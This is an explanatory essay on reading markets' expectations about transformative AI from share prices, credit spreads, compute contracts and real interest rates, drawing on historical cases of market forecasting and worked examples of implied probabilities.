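# Reading AI timelines from asset prices when financing is circular

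## What does it take to read a forecast from a price?

What investors pay for shares, bonds and long contracts depends partly on what they expect to happen, so an observer can try to infer their expectations from prices. Economists and AI researchers have used this method to ask when investors think AI will transform the economy, and their answers conflict. Some people cite the valuations of AI shares, which Chen (2026) calls extraordinary in *Hedging the Singularity*, as proof that investors expect something enormous. Others cite moderate interest rates as proof of the opposite. If investors expected to be much richer soon, or dead, they would save less and borrowers would have to pay more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) based a forecasting method on this effect in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. According to *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025),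 a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they read the market as implying that such AI "is not coming for some time". Much of the money behind AI moves in a circle, from chipmakers and cloud companies to AI labs (the companies that train the most advanced models) and back again as payment for chips and computing.

*Transformative AI* is AI that greatly and lastingly changes living standards, either through much faster growth or through a threat to human survival. This definition follows Andrews and Farboodi (2025), *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and is based on AI's consequences rather than its abilities. Many forecasters instead ask when a machine will pass some set of tests of general intelligence. A machine could pass them all and change little for years, in which case investors would have little reason to pay more or less for anything.

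An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities over dates, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one. A *market-implied forecast* is the expectation that would make an observed price correct, given a stated pricing model. People who quote market-implied forecasts tend to leave out the pricing model, which is the source of most of the disagreement.

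### The pricing rule

The model behind nearly all of this work fits on one line. For an asset that makes a single payment Y at some future date,

price = E(M × Y)

E stands for the expected value, the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen. M is the *discount factor*, which is what one unit of consumption at that date is worth today. The price of an asset that pays on many dates is the sum of the values of its payments. Andrews and Farboodi note that the rule requires only that there be no arbitrage, meaning no riskless way to get something for nothing.

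M takes a different value in each possible future. It is low in futures where people are rich, because one more dollar adds little to a rich person's life, and high in futures where people are poor. Where everyone is dead it is zero. (Linking M to people's wealth in this way takes assumptions beyond the absence of arbitrage, about who trades and which risks they can trade. Those assumptions cause trouble below.)

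The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a term for how the two things move together, so the rule also reads:

price = E(M) × E(Y) + Cov(M, Y)

E(Y) is the payoff that investors expect. E(M) is the price of a guaranteed payment of one unit at that date, which equals 1/(1 + r)^h at a yearly interest rate r over h years. The covariance adjusts for risk. Most assets pay best in good times, when M is low, so their covariance is negative and their price is below the expected payoff discounted at the interest rate. Their buyers therefore earn more on average than the interest rate, and that extra return is the *risk premium*.

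A high price can therefore come from a high expected payoff, a low interest rate or a small risk premium, and the price alone does not distinguish between them. Suppose an asset costs $100 today and makes one uncertain payment in ten years. If the interest rate is 2% and investors want a premium of 5 percentage points, they must expect a payment of about $197. If they want only 2 points, they must expect about $148, and if the interest rate is also only 1%, about $134.

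The last two adjustments both matter for US shares at the moment, especially the risk premium. In its November 2026 financial stability report, the US Federal Reserve attributed high share valuations partly to enthusiasm for AI. It also said the premium investors demand for holding shares was near the bottom of its historical range, according to the Chinese-language summary by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*. Some of what looks like optimism about profits may therefore be tolerance of risk.

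### A ten-year claim

Suppose a claim costs $30 and pays $100 ten years from now if some event has happened by then, and nothing otherwise. If a dollar in ten years were worth a dollar today, this price would imply that buyers put the probability at 30%.

At an interest rate of 1%, a sure $100 in ten years costs $90.53. The claim costs $30, which is 33% of that, so the implied probability is 33%. At 5%, the sure $100 costs $61.39, and the implied probability rises to 49%. A buyer who could have earned 5% elsewhere gives up more by tying up $30 for a decade, and so needs better odds.

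That calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to investors whether or not the event happens. Now let the event make them rich, so that a dollar after it is worth half as much to them as a dollar without it. This does not take an economic miracle. Economists measure how fast the value of extra money fades with a number called relative risk aversion; at a value of 2, which Andrews and Farboodi use in their own calculations, consumption only 41% higher is enough to halve the worth of a dollar. Write p for the probability of the event and k for the worth of a dollar with the event relative to its worth without. Then

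price of the claim ÷ price of the sure $100 = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With k at one half and interest at 1%, the left side is 0.33 and p is 50%. Investors pay only $30 despite that probability because the money would arrive when they least need it. If the event would make them poor instead, and k is 2, the claim works as insurance and the same $30 price implies a probability of only 20%.

| Worth of a dollar if the event happens | Implied probability, 1% interest | Implied probability, 5% interest |
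|---|---|---|
| The same as without it | 33% | 49% |
| Half as much | 50% | 66% |
| Twice as much | 20% | 32% |

The bottom row has a counterpart in AI shares. In Chen's model, investors fear a singularity, a runaway acceleration of AI that displaces their own consumption, and they buy AI shares as a hedge against it. They cannot buy the private AI capital that would protect them better, so they bid up the shares. If so, anyone who ignores the hedging will overestimate how likely investors think a singularity is. The model is a demonstration of a possible mechanism more than a measurement. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but a loop of AI agents produced everything in the paper except the preface.

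A claim that pays out on human extinction would be worth nothing at any probability, because nobody would collect and M would be zero. Suppose instead that the claim pays out on an ordinary event, and that investors see a separate 10% chance of extinction within the ten years. That chance takes a tenth off the value of both the claim and the sure $100, so their ratio and the implied probability stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi prove the general result that the ratio of two prices for the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value. The ratio therefore also leaves out a world of such plenty that nobody wants another dollar. Any sign of either extreme would have to come from the level of the sure price, which means from interest rates.

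### Belief and model together

All six probabilities in the table are correct readings of a $30 price, given their assumptions, but the price alone is not enough to tell which assumptions hold. Economists call this the *joint-hypothesis problem*. It goes back to Eugene Fama's work on market efficiency, which nobody can test without also assuming a model of what prices ought to be. Similarly, reading a forecast from a price tests a belief and a pricing model together, so when the result looks odd, either may be wrong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) applies the point to AI shares. If a share looks expensive, investors may have mispriced it, or the analyst's model may leave out the firm's options for growth or misjudge its risk.

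Interest rates raise the same difficulty. In the 2023 essay that grew into their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and suggested that either transformative AI is a long way off or investors are radically underestimating how soon it will come. A third possibility is that investors expect it soon, but the model linking their expectations to interest rates is wrong for this case.

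Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. In the simplest model, where one representative consumer stands for the whole economy, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome (ruin or limitless plenty) is less likely. In a model with different kinds of people, the same fall is consistent with faster growth if the gains go to shareholders and bond buyers expect to end up poorer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that their data cannot distinguish between these nearly opposite forecasts. The second model also gives reason to doubt that the market has a single belief, since the people who set bond prices may not be the people who set share prices.

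An observer can still learn something by comparing assets that depend on different parts of the rule. For example, an error in the assumed risk premium badly distorts a forecast read from share prices but has much less effect on one read from government bond prices.

### Four signals

**Interest rates.** The US government sells inflation-protected Treasury bonds, known as TIPS, which pay modest interest twice a year and return the principal after as long as 30 years, with both adjusted for inflation. These payments don't depend on how AI turns out, so Y is fixed and the price reveals E(M) alone. That is why Andrews and Farboodi chose to study bonds. The yield on such a bond is the *real interest rate*, the rate after expected inflation. A sure unit of consumption 30 years away costs 0.74 units today at a real rate of 1%, and 0.41 at 3%, so modest changes in the rate reflect large changes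 in how people value the distant future.

Interest rates are an imperfect guide to AI timelines because they also respond to everything else that affects saving and borrowing. 樊 notes that Treasury yields rose markedly between the Federal Reserve's spring and November 2026 reports. But ordinary Treasury yields also reflect expected inflation and worries about government debt, so the rise by itself is poor evidence about AI.

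**Share prices.** Shareholders receive whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else, through dividends and share buybacks, on no fixed date and with no end. AI affects the price through both the firm's profits and M, and its effect on profits differs between firms. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which includes an appendix on what investors seem to expect, artificial general intelligence that transformed the economy should raise the share prices of firms that own it or supply what it needs, and lower those of firms it could replace. These effects partly cancel in a broad index. A single firm's shares avoid this cancellation, but a chipmaker can prosper for years on the spending of customers who turn out to be wrong about AI.

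**Credit spreads.** A lender to a technology company or a data-centre developer receives interest on fixed dates and the principal at the end, unless the borrower defaults. The *credit spread* is the loan's extra yield over a government bond of the same length. It covers expected default losses plus a risk premium. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a spread of one percentage point implies a default probability of about 1.7% a year, or less if part of the spread is premium.

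A lender never receives more than the borrower promised, so spreads reflect the chance of failure within the life of the loan and almost nothing about the chance of enormous success. This is one reason share and debt prices can seem to disagree. In *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that share prices had run far ahead of debt-market pricing, which they took as a sign of tension. They may be right, but a small chance of vast profits would also raise share prices and leave spreads almost unchanged.

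In a compute contract, a customer, often an AI lab, promises to pay a cloud company or data-centre owner over several years for computing capacity. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of these contracts never trade, so an observer has no market price from which to infer a forecast and must instead work out how much the customer would have to earn for the contract to make sense.

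*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in signed leases that have not started, and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, at seven big technology firms. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if equipment loses too much of its value. Under the pricing rule, these figures are not directly comparable with a firm's debt because they are undiscounted. At 5%, $10 a year for ten years is worth about $77 today, not $100. A guarantee also costs the guarantor money only if the equipment loses too much value, so its face value is the most it could cost.

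A signature is also weaker evidence of belief than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats heavy spending on AI as informative because the firms have their own money at stake, but it also lists reasons to discount that evidence. Firms may spend because they fear a rival will reach AGI first, whatever they think about when AGI will arrive, and the biggest investors are often the firms that announce the shortest timelines.

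Reading a forecast from shares, spreads or contracts assumes that customers' money doesn't come from the firms they buy from. In *circular financing*, the investor is also a supplier or customer of the firm it funds, so part of the money returns to the investor. Quartz (2026) describes a typical case from the BIS's 2026 annual report, in which chipmakers and large cloud companies take stakes in AI labs, which then commit to buying chips or computing for years ahead. The chips and sales are real, but an investor who mistakes those sales for outside demand will overestimate Y, and an observer who then works back from the share price will mistake the chipmaker's own spending for a forecast about AI.

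## How well have market prices forecast events and technologies before?

A price is useful as a forecast only if the investors who set it know something about the outcome. We can check whether they did in a few past cases, because traders were trying to guess a fact that later became public.

### Where traders knew more than the public

In the early 1980s, central Florida, around Orlando, produced more than 98% of US frozen concentrated orange juice. A freeze there destroys fruit and raises the price of juice, but the juice market has no effect on the weather. Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, used this to test whether the futures price (the price agreed today for juice delivered later) contained information that the official weather forecasts lacked. He found a statistically significant relation between price changes and subsequent errors in the National Weather Service's temperature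 forecasts for the region. Vaughan Williams, in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?*, explains that a price rise during the day suggests colder weather than the official forecast, and a fall suggests warmer weather. Roll told a Florida newspaper that the traders had their own meteorologists and a bigger incentive than the weather service to be right.

Roll also found that temperature surprises explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in juice prices. Economists who doubt that markets are rational cited that figure for years. *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* (Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues, 2003) showed that the figure is low because it averages over days when the weather cannot matter. A drop from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't harm oranges, but a drop from 30 to 25 devastates the crop. A model that allowed for this explained about half of the price variation around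 freezing temperatures. Only 4.5% of winter days were that cold, but they accounted for two-thirds of the winter's price variation. So the juice price is a good guide to the weather on a few days a year and moves for other reasons on the rest. An observer who didn't know about the freezing point would misread most of its movements.

In a more famous case, the space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 on the morning of 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, tracked the shares of the four main contractors minute by minute. At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because there were far more sell orders than buy orders. Shares in Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell by 5% to 9% at their lowest points, but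 people kept buying them and they closed down only 2% to 3%. Thiokol closed down 11.86%. Investors had singled out Thiokol that same day, while a presidential commission took until June to conclude that seals in its boosters had failed in the cold.

The $200 million fall in Thiokol's value also looks about the right size. Maloney and Mulherin add up $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, some $40 million of profit forgone on repairs, and $150 million of profit on a later NASA contract that the firm stopped bidding for. The last two figures assume a 10% profit margin, so the match is rough. Thiokol also depended on NASA for more of its sales than the others did (18%, against 9% to 12%), but Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would have justified a fall of only about 4.5%.

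A NASA analyst had warned about the seals in July 1985, and on the morning of the launch Thiokol engineers recommended a delay. Maloney and Mulherin could not establish how knowledge of the problem reached the market. They found no reported insider sale until 24 February, and all those who sold Thiokol shares before the halt together avoided only about $114,000 in losses.

This is one event with four suspects, and people retell it because investors got it right. Investors can be just as quick when they are wrong. On 8 September 2008, an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online. Traders mistook it for news of a new bankruptcy, and the shares fell as much as 76% within minutes before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading.

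The third case is older, and the evidence for it is weaker. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. The engineers would not tell him, so he looked up which firms produced the candidate metals. The share price of the Lithium Corporation of America had climbed while the others had not, and he circulated a memo titled "The Stock Market Speaks". He had correctly identified the metal as lithium, but RAND suppressed the memo.

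The memo is lost, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the exercise from old newspapers. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test of 1 March 1954, and to $13.125 about three weeks after it. Over 1954 they gained 461%, while shares in the three rival producers that Newhard tracked each gained between 61% and 64%.

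In Alchian's own account, the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, but they did not reach $13 until late March. If that was the rise he noticed, he noticed it after the test, and after the *Wall Street Journal* had called lithium "the key" to a new hydrogen bomb on 28 January. Lithium producers were also doing well because makers of grease and ceramics wanted more of the metal. In November 1953 the firm reported nine-month earnings of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year before.

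Alchian's inference was correct, but the 1953 prices were thin evidence for it. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the inference formally with newly collected prices. The rise in the firm's share price was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December when measured against its ordinary returns between January and July 1953. If the baseline ends in June instead, the rise is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If the baseline also includes April to December 1954, most of the signal disappears until the end of March, by which time newspapers were covering the bomb test widely. Struby points out that those later months may contain the market's continuing reaction to the bomb, which would make them a poor measure of normal returns.

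The inference was also limited, since it only required choosing among four metals. The same share price was a much less obvious guide to profits. Newhard considers the rise reasonable in hindsight, given the arms race that followed. But from 1953 to 1956 the firm's net income did not double, even though its sales grew more than fivefold.

Prediction markets remove some of the guesswork from reading prices, because their contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. According to *Prediction Markets*, a review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), the average error of election markets by election day was about 1.5 percentage points, and such markets beat most moderately sophisticated alternatives. Traders need something to disagree about, they explain in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *The Power of Predictive Markets*, so widely discussed events suit these markets best, and ambiguous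 public information may encourage trading more than private information does. Much of the record therefore concerns elections, sport and entertainment, and there is less evidence on harder questions. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market in geopolitical risks but dropped it after critics called it "terrorism futures", according to NBER's *Can Markets Predict the Future?*

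### Prices that move too much

Election contracts expire within months, and the result then shows whether the price was right. Shares have no expiry date, so Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, compared the US stock market's price with the dividends that firms later paid.

Write p for the price in some year, and p* for the value in that year of all the later dividends, discounted at a constant rate. Investors in that year could not know p*, but if p was their best forecast of it, then

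p* = p + forecast error

The best forecast already uses everything investors know, so its errors are uncorrelated with it. Otherwise, investors could have improved the forecast. The variance of p* therefore equals the variance of p plus the variance of the error, so the price p has to vary less than p*, the value it forecasts. Shiller found the opposite. Dividends and p* grew smoothly, while prices swung widely around p*. Between 1880 and 1991, the inflation-adjusted US index was at times more than twice the value of later dividends discounted at 6%, and at times less than half.

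The main reply to Shiller is that he was wrong to assume a constant discount rate. Investors demand a higher return when they are poor or frightened and a lower one when they feel safe, and small changes in that return have large effects on prices. Consider a share expected to pay $3 next year and 2% more each year after that. If investors require a return of 5%, it is worth $100. If they require 4%, it is worth $150, even though expected dividends haven't changed. Shiller anticipated the objection and included a way to assess how much such changes could matter. Economists still disagree about how much excess price movement remains after accounting for them. A reappraisal by Anghel and Caraiani (2021) is titled *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*. In *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), Shiller describes a growing acceptance in his profession that psychological and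 social factors also move prices.

Changes in the return investors require could explain much of the movement in share prices without any irrationality, but that movement would still carry no news about future payoffs. Whether the cause is mood or a changing required return, an observer who treats a 50% rise in share prices as a 50% better outlook for AI will be wrong.

Steep rises in single industries are closer to the case of AI. Eugene Fama, whose work underlies the joint-hypothesis problem, doubts that bubbles exist, if a bubble means an irrational price rise that predicts a fall. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this on the 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. On average, the industry's shares returned another 7% in the following year and 0% over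 two years, about the same as the rest of the market. This supports Fama's view to the extent that a steep rise did not, on average, predict a fall.

But 21 of the 40 crashed, which Greenwood and colleagues define as a fall of at least 40% within two years. The chance of a crash was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years, and the 19 others gained 46%. Few industries earned close to the average of zero, so a price can be a fair average of the possible outcomes and still be far from nearly every actual one.

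A sceptic could not easily have profited either. In the 21 crashes, prices peaked an average of six months after the run-up qualified, having risen another 30%. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999 and then more than doubled, but shareholders who held from then until March 2001 lost 32%, and those in software lost 36%. These investors, like many who bought into the telecom boom of those years, were right that computers would spread through the economy but wrong about how much the firms would earn from it, or how soon.

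Four of the 40 cases come from the dot-com boom and four from 1928 and 1929, so the sample contains fewer than 40 independent cases. A second sample, of 107 run-ups in 31 countries, gave similar results, with 53 crashes. Greenwood and colleagues also found that rising volatility, heavy issues of new shares, faster gains among the industry's younger firms and an accelerating price helped predict crashes. Sales growth did not help in the US data, though it had some predictive value abroad. Fast-growing revenue at AI firms is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems.

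### Four conditions for a good market forecast

In the cases where traders forecast well, the outcome came soon and was clear, some asset's payoff depended on it, and some people knew it or could work it out beforehand.

| Question | When the answer came | How clear it was | What paid out | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Florida freeze? | Within days | Thermometer reading | Juice futures | Meteorologists |
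| Who was at fault for Challenger? | Within five months | Official inquiry | Thiokol shares | Engineers at Thiokol and NASA |
| Which metal is in the bomb? | Within months, for insiders | Secret, then declassified | Shares in a small lithium producer | Bomb scientists |
| Who will win the election? | On a fixed day | Official count | A contract on the result | Pollsters, roughly |
| When will transformative AI arrive? | Unknown, perhaps decades | Open to dispute | No single asset | Possibly nobody |

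Traders have less incentive to correct a wrong price when the event is far away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents, and a trader knows that the true probability is 60%. The trader's expected gain is 20%. That is an excellent return if the event is a month away, but over ten years it is only 1.8% a year. A government bond will usually return more without the risk, so the trader has no reason to correct the error. Owners of shares and long bonds can sell early, but they profit only if other investors have come to agree with them by then. They are therefore betting on what other investors will believe in a year or two, which may have little to do with when AI arrives.

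The best evidence on how well share prices forecast at longer range extends a few years ahead. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2014), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, found that US share prices since 1960 had become better at predicting firms' earnings three to five years ahead, but no better at shorter range. This is mildly encouraging for estimating a chipmaker's 2030 profits from its share price today. Two newer studies do little to extend the range. Struby's retest weakened the Alchian case, and Andrews and Farboodi's results on how long-term bond yields moved when AI firms released new models can be read in the two nearly opposite ways described earlier.

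Transformative AI also has no moment when everyone would agree it had arrived. It is defined by a great and lasting change in living standards, and confirming that a change has lasted takes years. National statistics would record faster growth late, and economists would argue about its cause. A researcher can ask a clearer question instead, such as how many AI chips firms will buy by 2028, but the answer is then a forecast of chip sales. The researcher would still need a separate argument, which prices can't provide, to link those sales to living standards.

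A further difficulty is finding an asset whose payoff depends mainly on the event being forecast. Newhard left Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of his test, although all three produced candidate materials, because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have retail, software and advertising businesses that would matter to shareholders even if AI disappointed. Shares in a specialist chipmaker are closer to a pure bet on AI, but they are a bet on AI spending. The gains from transformative AI might go to private firms, to customers through lower prices, or to owners of land and power stations, and no asset would pay off for investors who correctly forecast extinction.

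The engineers who worried about Thiokol's seals had facts that the public lacked, and those facts could have reached prices through a few sales or phone calls. People inside AI labs have similar facts about unreleased models, so prices might plausibly anticipate such a model by weeks or months. But no one can leak what AI will do to the economy in 2035, because those facts don't exist yet. Weather markets have the same limit. Prices of temperature futures respond to an unusual spell only in the two weeks before it, because beyond about ten days no forecast is likely to beat the historical average. Investors can still have sensible opinions about AI's long-term future, as respondents to surveys on AI timelines do, but there is no special reason to expect a price that averages opinions to be accurate.

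The older cases were also easier because trading did not affect the outcome. Orange juice traders could not change Florida's weather, and buying lithium shares did not cause lithium to be used in the bomb. High AI share prices, by contrast, help AI firms pay for the data centres and chips on which progress in AI partly depends, so investors' expectations can affect the outcome they are trying to predict.

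## Would interest rates rise if investors expected transformative AI?

The US government owes its bondholders the same payments whichever firms profit from AI, so bond prices avoid some of the problems that make share prices hard to interpret. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a forecasting method around bonds, arguing that real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within the next few decades. They turned the essay into a paper that November, were still revising it in June 2026, and have made the same argument throughout.

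### Why savers would demand a higher rate

Suppose a woman who earns $50,000 a year learns that she will earn $500,000 a year from 2030. She has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to her then than it does today, and she may want to borrow against her future income. If everyone is in her position, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so the interest rate rises until enough people agree to lend. Now suppose she learns instead that humanity will probably be extinct by 2030. She again has little reason to save, and the rate again rises. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin explains that because interest rates rise in both cases, they are easier to interpret than share prices, which might rise in the first case and would fall in the second.

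The simplest version of the theory adds these forces together:

real rate = impatience + extinction risk + (risk aversion × growth) − ½ × (risk aversion)² × variance of growth

All the terms are yearly. Impatience is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later simply because it is sooner. Extinction risk is the probability of extinction in a given year, and growth is the expected growth of consumption per person. Risk aversion, introduced earlier, is how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. In models that separate people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time, the dislike of uneven consumption determines how growth affects the rate. The last term accounts for the precautionary saving of people who are unsure of their future income, which lowers the rate.

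Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and risk aversion at 1. Leaving uncertainty aside, growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. No real rate in the essay's data exceeded 5%. Economists usually put this kind of risk aversion between 0.5 and 5, and even at 0.5, growth of 30% would give a real rate of 16%.

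If investors expected a 10% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, the interest rate would be about 13%, but that risk would leave humanity a 4% chance of surviving 30 years. A 1% yearly risk would raise the rate by only one point, even though it implies a 26% chance of extinction over 30 years. Moderate worries about extinction therefore raise interest rates much less than the dramatic examples suggest.

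A moderate chance of a boom may raise long-term interest rates only slightly. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next 30 years, and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. Average growth is then 7.6%, which gives a real rate of 8.6% in the formula. But the formula's variance term is accurate only when growth follows a bell curve, so it is safer here to price the bond directly, which gives a 30-year yield of 3.7%. In a boom, the bond's owner would be thousands of times richer, so a payment from it would be worth almost nothing to them. In the other 80% of cases, the payment is worth as much as if no boom were possible. The chance of a boom therefore lowers the bond's value by about a fifth, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to its annual yield.

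Uncertainty can further dampen the rise in interest rates. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model of an AI boom in which people save heavily as a precaution and rates rise only moderately. The prospect of a disaster that ruined people without killing them would push rates down, because people would save more to prepare for it. Chow and colleagues accept this and limit their claim about catastrophe to extinction.

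### Growth and real rates across countries

Before this work, economists who compared growth with real interest rates had mostly found a weak or even negative relationship, as Andrews and Farboodi note. Chow and colleagues blame the way those economists measured real rates. Most government bonds pay fixed sums of money, so estimating the real rate requires subtracting expected inflation from the yield. The usual method estimates expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, it would have used the previous year's US inflation of 3.7%, although professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead. Old bonds also carried a risk of default, which probably explains why estimated real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars.

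The relationship between growth and interest rates also depends on the time horizon. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows over the next year or two, so high rates go with low growth. Over a decade or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on saving should dominate. A study of short-term rates could therefore find a negative relationship even if the theory is right about 30-year bonds.

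The 2023 essay tested the theory with little more than scatterplots. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. As the essay acknowledges, the periods overlap and growth in the four countries moves together, so the plots contain far fewer independent observations than points. Taking the fitted line "far too seriously", as the essay puts it, gives a forecast of 2.6% annual US growth over the next decade, based on the ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

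The November 2023 version added surveys by Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters, covering expected growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. Chow and colleagues compared these forecasts with ten-year real rates, adjusted for default risk. On inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. On ordinary bonds, after subtracting the inflation that forecasters expected, the real rate was only 0.19 points higher. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which are less affected by errors in measuring a country's default risk. Those estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53, and all but one were significant at the 5% level.

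If the 0.53 estimate held for any amount of growth, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points. That is around half the rise in the simplest formula, but it would still be obvious. However, the data contain no change close to that size. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, to keep outliers from distorting the results, though they report that the relationship stays positive without this step. They therefore measured how bond markets respond to small revisions in expected growth, and such revisions explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. This is decent evidence that real rates rise with expected growth, but weak evidence of how much they would rise in an unprecedented boom.

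It is also unclear how far they have shown that growth expectations cause higher rates. They claimed this in the abstract of the November 2023 version, but the section meant to prove it, using new patents as surprises about future growth, was still "in progress". They repeated the claim in the December 2024 abstract, which Climateer Investing reproduces in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more cautiously, as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth.

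The evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is thinner still. Nobody has a record of how that risk has changed, so the best studies are of individual life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People who expect to die sooner seem to invest less in the future. But when only some people expect to die early, others can still lend, so these studies don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone shares the risk.

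### From a yield to a probability

An observer who accepts the theory can turn it around and ask what probability of transformative AI a given yield implies. Take a bond that makes one inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years, and call the yield it would have if nobody expected transformative AI the *baseline*. Suppose that transformative AI arrives before the payment with probability p, and that it makes the payment worthless to the bond's owner, who is by then either dead or too rich to care. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and spreading that loss over 30 years gives

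yield = baseline − ln(1 − p) / 30

where ln is the natural logarithm. Andrews and Farboodi derive a more general version, in which extinction and limitless plenty have identical effects on bond prices. For a bond that also pays interest along the way, the formula is still right if the chance of arrival is the same every year.

A 10% probability adds 0.35 percentage points to the yield, a 50% probability adds 2.3, and a 90% probability adds 7.7. Real yields have often moved by a percentage point or two for ordinary reasons, so the method is much better at detecting near-certainty than at telling 10% from 30%.

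The 30-year real yield was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years, according to Halperin's interview with the Mercatus Center. That yield implies a 41% probability that transformative AI arrives within 30 years if the baseline is 1%, and zero if the baseline is 2.75%. Ordinary Treasury yields have risen since the spring, so the real yield may now be somewhat higher. Each extra quarter point would add 4 to 7 percentage points to these probabilities.

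| Baseline real yield | Where the baseline comes from | Implied probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Average 30-year yield during 2022 | 46% |
| 1% | A round number | 41% |
| 1.6% | 30-year yield at the end of 2022 | 29% |
| 2% | The formula, with 2% growth and risk aversion of 0.5 | 20% |
| 2.75% | The March 2026 yield itself, assuming AI explains none of it | 0% |
| 3% | The formula, with 2% growth and risk aversion of 1 | Below zero, so impossible |

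Nobody can observe the baseline, meaning the yield we would see without AI, and the case for each candidate is weak. The 2022 average is a doubtful baseline even though it comes mostly from before ChatGPT's release. The 30-year real yield was below zero as recently as March of that year, and Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic is probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Real yields were also about as high as today's in the early 2000s, when probably few bond investors were thinking about transformative AI, and that is a good reason to take a baseline near 2.75% seriously.

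Slow changes in the economy also shift the baseline for interest rates. Silicon Continent's *r without g* reports estimates that between 1950 and 2024 Americans' demand for assets grew by 415% of GDP, because of ageing, inequality and slowing growth, while the supply of assets grew by 31% of GDP. That pushed real rates down for decades. If the trend is now reversing, yields would rise even if expectations about AI had not changed.

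AI can also raise yields by increasing demand for borrowing, even if no investor expects it to be transformative. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued to help build data centres. Firms that borrow on this scale compete with the government for the same savings, which probably pushes up interest rates already. An observer who compared yields with a 2022 baseline would mistake that increase for a sign that investors expect transformative AI.

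The formula does set a rough ceiling on the probability. For a yield of 2.75% to imply a 90% probability, the baseline would have to be about −4.9%, far below anything in recent history. Even a baseline of zero gives only 56%. So if transformative AI would make bonds worthless to their owners, investors as a group did not consider its arrival by 2056 close to certain.

This ceiling is higher for milder transformations. Suppose AI only doubles people's consumption compared with a world without it. With risk aversion of 2, a dollar is then worth a quarter as much as it would be otherwise, so the bond keeps some of its value and the 41% in the table becomes 54%. Similarly, Halperin thinks interest rates can rule out growth of 30%, or even 10%, arriving soon, but that growth of 5%, which he calls "astounding", would be hard to detect.

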